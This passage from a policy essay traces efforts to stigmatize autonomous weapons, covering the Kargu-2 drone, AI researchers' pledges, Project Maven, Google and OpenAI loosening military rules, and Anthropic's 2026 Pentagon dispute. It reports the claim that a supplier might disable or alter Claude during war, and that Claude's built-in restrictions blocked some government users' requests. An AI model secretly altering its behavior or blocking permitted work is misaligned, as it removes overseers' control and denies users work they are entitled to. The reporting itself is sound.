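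Many more states support a treaty now than in 2021, so the reports may have helped. But they have not yet given the Campaign evidence comparable to the hospital records on landmines, because a wound does not show whether a person or a program chose the victim. Dominican Republic Post's *'Attacks will be fully autonomous'* (2026) opens with Tetiana Bubynets, who collapsed on the asphalt when a Russian drone exploded at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Stories like hers move people, but a pilot could have steered that drone. To prove that no pilot did, investigators would need its software or testimony from the soldiers who launched it.

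The first reported victims are also unlikely to win much sympathy, because they were Russian soldiers in an invading army and many people who dislike autonomous weapons want Ukraine to win. Campaigners who argue from human dignity have to object to these deaths as well, though those concerned with civilian harm can wait for a case with civilian victims.

In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu, who opposes a ban, wrote that a drone pursuing a retreating army may not recognize a soldier who is unconscious or trying to surrender. Using a drone known to lack this ability may amount to an order to take no prisoners, which most people already consider a crime. Nasu thinks commanders can avoid the problem by limiting where and when such weapons operate. But verified footage of a drone killing a surrendering man on its own would probably do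 more for the Campaign than any number of tests.

### What users and makers have paid

STM is the best-documented case, and its sales grew. A year after the panel's report, the company said that at least 20 countries wanted the Kargu, according to Editorji's *This military drone with AI attacks enemies without operator's command*. By May 2026, it had exported the drone to 15 countries on four continents. One of them belongs to both NATO and the EU. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Export of Turkish AI-Enabled Armed Drones to NATO/EU Country Raises Risk Concerns* (2026), labels that sale a hazard, but in Adler-Nissen's terms the label came without a loss of status.

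Kokhanovskyy is also still in the business. Small Wars Journal reports that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, which will need a person only at the last step.

Turkey, Russia and Israel have all faced sanctions or restrictions on arms sales, but for reasons other than autonomous weapons. The United States sanctioned Demir and his agency in December 2020 because Turkey had bought Russian air defense missiles. Russia is under sanctions for invading Ukraine, and several European governments restricted arms exports to Israel over its conduct in Gaza as a whole. Some government may have refused to buy or license an autonomous weapon on moral grounds without outsiders learning of it.

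Condemnation has mostly been general. António Guterres told the November conference to prevent the use and spread of "these merciless weapons", but he named no user in the remarks that Deen quotes. The clearest consequence in any of these cases is that STM and Turkish officials felt they had to deny the panel's account in 2021, though by 2026 STM was using the word "autonomous" to sell the same drone.

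## Pledges by AI researchers and companies

Autonomous weapons need software that can recognize a target, and in the 2010s many of the people best able to write it worked at universities or at companies that had never sold a weapon. If they refused to help, the weapons would be harder to build, whatever diplomats in Geneva decided. Between 2015 and 2018, thousands of them signed one or more of three public statements against autonomous weapons. But most of the signatures were on appeals to governments, and only one of the statements included a promise not to help develop the weapons.

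### Two letters and a pledge

Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, helped organize the first statement, which came out at a large AI conference in July 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which would not cover defensive guns like the Phalanx. Its signers made no promises about their own work. They predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and warlords. They also wrote that most AI researchers had no interest in building weapons and did not want others to "tarnish their field" and turn the public against AI. Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 20,171 signatures, of which 2,981, about one in seven, came from AI and robotics researchers.

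The second letter, in August 2017, came from 116 company founders in 26 countries, according to the organizers' press release. They included Elon Musk, as well as Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. The published list includes no founder or chief executive of Google itself, Amazon, Microsoft or Facebook. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) asked governments "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers" and offered the founders' technical advice. Fortune (2017) pointed out that the letter was more cautious than its press release, which called for a ban. A founder could therefore sign without endorsing a ban or agreeing to turn away military customers.

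In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, which had also made *Slaughterbots*, asked for a stronger commitment. Signers of its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promised neither to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons nor to support others who did. They also called on governments to pass strong laws, and said they were binding themselves because such laws were absent. More than 160 organizations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the launch, according to Conn's *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018). DeepMind signed as an organization, and Hassabis and Musk signed personally. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, spoke openly of stigma and called the weapons "as disgusting and destabilizing as bioweapons".

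The companies most likely to build such weapons did not sign. The Outline's *AI developers promise they won’t automate murder, with one notable exception* pointed out that the missing companies included Northrop Grumman, Boeing, General Atomics and Textron, which together had 66 per cent of the American market for military drones. Most of the individual signers were scientists and academics, and probably few of them were planning to make weapons. The promise therefore required them to give up little in 2018, much as the 1899 ban on gas shells required little of governments that had none.

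### The boycott of KAIST

A boycott three months before the pledge required more of its participants than the pledge did. In February 2018 KAIST, one of South Korea's best universities, opened a research center with the arms company Hanwha Systems, which makes cluster munitions and the SGR-A1 sentry gun. Korean media had mentioned projects such as armed quadcopters and unmanned submarines with AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018). Walsh said in TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no* that he and his colleagues had first asked for assurances in private, more than a month earlier, but received none.

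On April 4, 56 researchers in 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, announced that they would boycott KAIST until its president promised that the center would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or contribute to its projects. The president, Sung-Chul Shin, responded within hours. He denied any intention to build "killer robots" and made the promise in almost exactly the researchers' words (Conn, 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*). Walsh thought some questions remained, but after consulting the other signers, he called off the boycott on April 9.

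The boycott worked because KAIST, as a university, depends on other academics for visitors, joint projects and its reputation in a way that an arms company does not. The researchers' demand was also specific, and Shin could meet it with a statement.

It is less clear what changed inside the center. It stayed open, and Shin told Times Higher Education that it would work on logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training (*Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*). Software that steers a drone around obstacles can also steer an armed drone, and the researchers did not ask for inspections. If KAIST had never meant to build autonomous weapons, the boycott achieved little beyond a public promise. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who favors such weapons, found it "a bit extreme" to boycott an entire university over one laboratory, according to Crowder (2018). But a boycott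 of the laboratory alone would have put little pressure on Shin.

### Project Maven

Google's employees could also withhold their labor. In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to interpret drone video. Maven picked out objects for people to look at, so it was not an autonomous weapon, but its results could help aim drone strikes.

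More than 4,000 Google employees eventually signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). They also warned that the project would make it harder for Google to compete for talent. Google described its work as "non-offensive", and a spokesman said most people had signed before the company could explain it (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *'The business of war'*). About a dozen people resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Peter Asaro, one of the philosophers who had founded the robot arms control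 committee with Noel Sharkey, published a statement by academics supporting the employees.

In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Days later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not design or deploy weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others do so. Google would keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue.

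This was a real concession, but narrower than the employees' demand. They had wanted Google to stay out of warfare technology altogether, whereas the principles restricted products according to their principal purpose. Maven's principal purpose was arguably to analyze video, so a later manager could have read the principles as permitting it. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold Google to the principles.

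Few companies followed Google's example. In 2019 the Dutch peace group PAX asked 50 technology companies in 12 countries about their policies (summarized in Klare 2019, *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons*). PAX rated seven companies, including Google, as following best practice, 22 as medium concern, and 21, including Amazon, Microsoft and Intel, as high concern. A company could be rated high concern for doing relevant military work and not answering the questionnaire, so the ratings measure openness as well as conduct.

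### What researchers thought

Surveys are a better guide to opinion in the field than petitions, which only supporters sign. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but were less opposed to other military uses, particularly logistics. In 2020 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a survey of 160 American AI professionals, most of whom were positive or neutral about working with the Pentagon.

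The 2015 signers were probably right that most of their colleagues did not want to build AI weapons. But those colleagues objected much more to the weapons than to the military as a customer. A company could expect most of its researchers to tolerate a military contract as long as nobody described the product as a weapon.

### OpenAI and Google rewrite their rules

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". That day the company removed the ban on "military and warfare" without announcing it, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported. The revised policies still prohibited customers from using its products to "develop or use weapons" or to harm people.

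OpenAI first said it wanted clearer rules that were easier to remember. It then added that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson told Army Technology that it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed such projects. This is a fair point about cybersecurity, though OpenAI could have added an exception. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology who had joined the KAIST boycott, told The Intercept that the new wording left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as it did not work on a weapon in the narrow sense. She thought it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems around it.

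Google went further on February 4, 2025, and removed its promise about weapons. Hassabis, who had signed all three of the earlier statements, announced the new principles with another executive, James Manyika. They gave several reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*: AI had grown from a research topic into a general-purpose technology, governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks, and companies had to consider "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies that shared democratic values should work with governments to support national security.

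The argument about democracies is the strongest of these, and many people who dislike autonomous weapons would accept it. It justifies working with the armed forces of democratic countries, but the 2018 principles already allowed that. It does not explain why Google dropped the exclusion of weapons, unless Google wanted the option of helping to build them or customers had begun to object to the restriction.

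Google's commitments became looser in two steps:

| Date | What Google committed itself to |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | No weapons, and no other technology mainly meant to injure people |
| February 2025 | Benefits that substantially outweigh the risks; respect for international law and human rights |
| April 2026, Pentagon contract | Any lawful government purpose, but no autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" |

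The last row is based on *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of BBC reporting. Its key word, "appropriate", is also the key word in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Signers of the 2018 pledge could not support such weapons at all, but the contract allows the Pentagon to use Google's models in them with appropriate supervision.

### Contracts and resignations in 2025 and 2026

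In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on May 1, 2026, the Pentagon named eight companies that had agreed to provide AI on its classified networks: Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and the startup Reflection. Musk, who runs SpaceX, had also signed the pledge.

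Some of Google's staff fought the contract. Alex Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, drafted limits and oversight rules for government contracts and tried to win over senior colleagues, including Jeff Dean, a leading Google scientist who had signed the 2018 pledge. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that managers insisted Google would not give in, and that the company then quietly signed. He also asks how someone who had signed the pledge could stay at DeepMind. A signer might answer that supplying a general-purpose model to an army is not "support" for autonomous weapons. The pledge does not define "support", so quoting it cannot settle the matter.

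*'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left in June for the reason given in its headline. In October the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had used sick leave and holidays to stop working the day after Google announced its Pentagon deal in April. Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, left the same month as Liguori. He told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and seemed to know little about them. Google replied that it reviews all public-sector contracts consistently against its AI principles and acceptable use policy, and that employees can raise concerns safely.

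None of these protests is known to have changed a contract, but Liguori helped win a smaller concession. She told the BBC that her own contract in principle barred her from criticizing Google for life. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Google later reversed its position on gagging former staff.

### Why the promises gave way

Nobody monitored the pledge, and breaking it carried no penalty. The Outline wrote in 2018 that a company that broke its word would at worst look bad, and that a large contract might be worth the embarrassment. A company's own principles are weaker still, because the company can rewrite them. If Kirsch is right about how little Google can see, the Pentagon could break even the contract's looser terms without Google's managers finding out. A contract can also prevent a supplier from withdrawing. Breese reports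 that Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel, known as Project Nimbus, forbids them to shut down their services or deny them to particular government bodies.

The Pentagon could also find other suppliers. After Google left Maven, Palantir took on much of the work and built the system that American forces now use. With eight companies on the classified networks, one that withdrew would lose its whole contract but leave the Pentagon with seven other suppliers. By the time Google signed, the companies had also seen the Pentagon threaten Anthropic for refusing such terms.

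The technology's civilian uses made refusal harder. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) point out that face recognition, navigation and robotics all have such uses. They mention the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition that tracks targets with a small computer from the American company Nvidia. The engineers who designed that computer could all have signed the pledge and kept it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want universities and companies to state publicly how much they will cooperate with armies on such research, but they oppose restrictions on basic research and consider limits on AI hardware and software futile. They would prefer that nobody built autonomous weapons, but they wrote that the time for discussing a full ban, which thousands of researchers had requested nine years earlier, "seems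 increasingly in the past".

Signers had also pledged to avoid a kind of weapon that few of them would ever encounter in a recognizable form. Two months after the founders' letter, Bode and Huelss (2017) complained that the debate focused on sophisticated future machines rather than the "stupid" autonomous weapons that needed attention. An engineer who improves a drone's ability to follow a truck need not think of the result as a killer robot.

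General-purpose models weakened the employees' position further. Google needed engineers to work on Maven for the Pentagon, and they knew what the work was for. By 2026 Google could sell access to a model that thousands of people had already built for other reasons, and those who objected could not withdraw their work. Hassabis and Manyika wrote in 2025 that Google would consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on "general purpose, widely-available technology". That distinction may make sense for judging Google's responsibility, but a staff revolt would have the least effect on projects that rely on general-purpose technology.

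Changes in the labor market probably also mattered. The 2018 letter's warning about talent carried weight because skilled AI engineers were scarce and Google was still hiring fast. In January 2023 Google's parent company announced about 12,000 job cuts, and in April 2024 Google fired 28 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus. The most sought-after AI researchers could still find work anywhere, but most people who sign staff petitions are not in that position. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation and harm to their careers.

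Politics had changed in the same direction. After Russia invaded Ukraine, more people in the West saw arming a democracy as a duty, and competition with China gave companies a patriotic reason to accept military work. Under Donald Trump, the Pentagon made AI a central priority. The patriotic motive is hard to separate from the commercial one, because the government that made the patriotic argument was also offering the contracts.

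### The case that refusal still had a price

Defenders of the pledges can point out that Google's promise lasted six years and eight months. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. The withdrawal is the best evidence in this episode that a company gave up something valuable. But Google also admitted it lacked government certifications for parts of the contract, so it might have lost anyway.

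Replacing Google, an unusually capable supplier, on Project Maven must have taken the Pentagon some time and money, though there is no good estimate of how much. The program survived. The pledges and protests seem to have affected who did military AI work, and when, more than whether it was done. A delay can still be useful if governments use it to agree on rules, but the governments negotiating in Geneva did not.

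Some of the companies' later behavior also suggests that they expected disapproval. OpenAI deleted its military ban without announcing it, and Google kept a clause on autonomous weapons in a contract that otherwise allows any lawful use. OpenAI's silence is weak evidence of stigma and Google's clause is loosely worded, but a company that felt no pressure would have had little reason to stay silent or keep the clause.

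Tegmark welcomed the pledge in 2018 as a policy politicians had failed to put into effect. In February 2026 he said that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to act instead.

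## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026

While Google and OpenAI were loosening their rules on military work, Anthropic kept a restriction on autonomous weapons and lost its place as a Pentagon supplier. The government also labeled the company a "supply chain risk", and two courts disagreed about whether this was legal.

### The contract and the two exclusions

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations,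 but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could neither see what the military asked Claude to do nor switch the model off, so it had to trust the Pentagon to respect these limits.

In fall 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, defense secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause. Since Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, such a clause would cover them.

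Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

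Two days later, Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other implied that Claude was essential. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 27 Donald Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The company received the formal designation on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

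### The Pentagon's reasons

Michael had set out the case for the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, that the company wanted a role in approving operations, and that its leaders had questioned the use of their technology in one operation. He also complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic denied wanting any part in operational decisions, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to that operation.

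In public, Hegseth argued mainly about authority. He wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. Many supporters of a treaty would agree that a company's terms of service are a poor place for limits on autonomous weapons. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, made a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He wrote that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for barring contractors from using Claude in their civilian business.

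According to Common Dreams, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said the department had no interest in either use Anthropic had ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". If he was right, the two exclusions would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the dispute was mostly about who sets the limits. But a government that wanted to keep the option of using autonomous weapons later would have made the same demand.

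### Principle or reliability

Amodei did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them and would endanger American troops and civilians. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make such weapons more reliable. That research would have broken the 2018 pledge, whose signers promised not to take part in developing them.

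In the same statement, he called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and did not suggest that a more accurate model would make it acceptable. So he was willing to argue from principle to the Pentagon, but he did not make that kind of argument against weapons.

Some of Amodei's objections to autonomous weapons go beyond error rates. He argued that without proper oversight, the weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgment of professional soldiers. This resembles the Campaign's case for human control, except that Amodei thought "proper guardrails" could solve the problem once they existed. In an essay that January, he had also called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". This moral objection is to what a government might do with an obedient army of machines, and does not imply that a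 machine wrongs a soldier by killing him.

Amodei may have chosen the argument least likely to offend a customer. He gave the same reasons in private emails to Michael, but those also went to the customer. His leaked February 27 memo to staff is better evidence. Lin quotes him as writing that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic partly for holding "our red lines with integrity". This shows that he was proud of the refusal, but not whether it was based on moral or technical concerns.

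The case is therefore weak evidence of a moral stigma. Anthropic knew it was risking a lot, because Amodei refused after Hegseth had spelled out the penalty. The company estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", far more than the contract was worth. But it took that risk for both exclusions together, and nobody can tell whether it would have done so for the weapons exclusion alone.

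### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws that are challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two suits on March 9, one before Lin in San Francisco and one in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26. On April 8, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the other law, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against military needs during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

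On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and it relied instead on a loss of trust in the company. Lin found that the government's real motive was to punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which violates the First Amendment. She noted that the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years without calling them a risk, and that officials later discussed using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

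On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law at issue covers people who "manipulate" a system so as to "deny" or disrupt its operation. The majority read these verbs as requiring no bad motive, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) from CCIA, a trade group that had backed Anthropic. What mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors", not a supplier that openly enforces its contract.

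| Question | Lin, August 27 | Appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover a supplier that openly insists on restrictions? | No | Yes |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| What follows? | The first designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other business fall | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them |

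Neither court was reviewing the other, so both rulings stand. They also differ on the facts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the commercial model rather than the government version.

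Each court has good evidence for its view of the motive. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons the company's risk had grown, which supports Lin. But Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, because he threatened to apply the label if Anthropic refused his terms, not if it kept speaking publicly. The Pentagon probably acted for both reasons.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop that month. The petition was still pending on November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.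 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Rivals, staff, customers and Congress

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In the leaked memo, Amodei dismissed that deal's safeguards as "safety theater", and he later apologized for the memo. Google signed a deal in April. The Pentagon had given itself 180 days from March 5 to replace Claude. Ten days after that deadline, it was still preparing to move its last classified work to other models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

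Employees of the rival companies were more sympathetic than their managers. The day before the deadline, more than 100 Google workers asked for similar limits on the company's Gemini models, Fortune (2026) reports. They addressed their letter to Jeff Dean, the Google scientist who had signed the 2018 pledge. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's measures would discourage open debate about the risks of AI. These are small numbers compared with the more than 4,000 who had signed the letter on Project Maven, and Google signed its contract anyway.

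Customers reacted mostly with alarm. More than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic with doubts about associating with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin's injunction limited the damage, but in September Anthropic still said the designation had cost it billions in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), though the company had an interest in giving a high figure.

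The public was less punitive than the government. In the Morning Consult poll that March, more people wanted the government to negotiate with a company that refused such uses than to compel or ban it.

Congress had a small formal role. Hegseth had to notify several committees, and Lin found that his letters did not describe what milder measures he had considered. In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego relied on practical objections, much as Amodei had in his statement.

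### The Campaign's influence and the norm

The Campaign had little visible part in the dispute. Amodei did not mention the Campaign, the Geneva talks or a treaty in his statement. He used the Campaign's usual phrase, "fully autonomous weapons", but defined them as weapons that select and engage targets without a human. The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons the same way, so his wording does not establish where he got the idea. In the appeals court, 15 briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the government. None of the 15 came from the Campaign or its founding organizations. Most came from business groups, civil liberties organizations and former officials, whose main concerns were free speech and the government's power over its suppliers.

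The campaign may have influenced Anthropic indirectly. The letters and pledges of 2015 to 2018 had made it normal for AI researchers to object to these weapons, and Anthropic recruits from the same profession. But a company that knew how often its model made mistakes could have reached the same position without the campaign.

The dispute gave the norm some publicity and led the Pentagon to deny that it wanted weapons without human involvement. Google's contract two months later kept its loosely worded clause on autonomous weapons. Suppliers and officials evidently still thought they needed to reassure people about the subject.

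The dispute probably weakened the norm's influence on conduct. Adler-Nissen's steps in imposing a stigma fit the treatment of Anthropic better than that of any maker of autonomous weapons. The government labeled the company, tied it to a stereotype of left-wing ideologues, told contractors to avoid it and stripped it of its status as a trusted supplier. The stigma was incomplete, since other agencies kept working with Anthropic on Mythos, but STM, the maker of the Kargu, has faced nothing comparable.

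Other companies can now see the risk of holding firm on a restriction. Under the appeals court's ruling, a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable can make a supplier a security risk. A rehearing could remove that penalty, but it would not give companies a way to keep Claude or any other model out of autonomous weapons while still selling to the Pentagon. Even Lin's ruling allows the Pentagon to buy from a supplier that accepts its terms.

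## Campaigns to make frontier AI development unacceptable

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in autonomous weapons but kept building more capable versions of it. Since 2023, other campaigners have tried to make frontier AI unacceptable, by which they mean both the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the effort to build stronger ones. Opponents of autonomous weapons could tell engineers and soldiers that they objected to only one use of AI, while opponents of frontier AI have to turn people against the development of a product that many of them use at work.

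### From a pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, which had published the researchers' statements against autonomous weapons, made the first of these appeals in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. They did not want to ban all AI research or withdraw products already on sale, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) counts more than 30,000 signers. They included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

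No leading lab paused, and Musk founded an AI company that year. Aguirre credits the letter with starting a global debate, which is fair, but the signers had asked for a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), objected that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a good reason to doubt that six months would have helped safety research much, but the signers also wanted to give governments time to write rules, which did not require better models.

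A milder appeal followed on September 22, 2025, when more than 200 prominent people called for international "red lines" that AI must not cross. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reports that they included ten Nobel laureates, as well as scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) leaves the choice of limits to governments but sets a deadline of the end of 2026 for an agreement. The call has since grown to more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organizations. By early December 2026, governments had announced no agreement.

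A month after that call, the Future of Life Institute asked for much more. In its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, signers demanded "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans. More than 700 people had signed at the launch on October 22, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the institute later counted almost 65,000. The unusually varied signers included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon, eight Nobel laureates, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind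 and Meta.

Nobody had built a superintelligence in 2025, so the statement did not condemn any existing product. Signers who worked at AI companies made no promises about their own jobs, and most signers of the weapons letters had made no promises either. A developer could always reply that its next model would not be superintelligent.

Eleven months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with a similar aim. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports that the bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress, but that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer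 Swante Scholz, thought that the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity" on the current path. He could say so publicly while still working there, which suggests that his colleagues see the danger more as something to debate than as a reason to be ashamed.

Protest groups have targeted particular companies. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful models until people know how to make them safe. Stop AI, a San Francisco Bay Area group, has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading labs stopped. Neither striker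 got what he asked for.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, four American nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to bar the five developers from building or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

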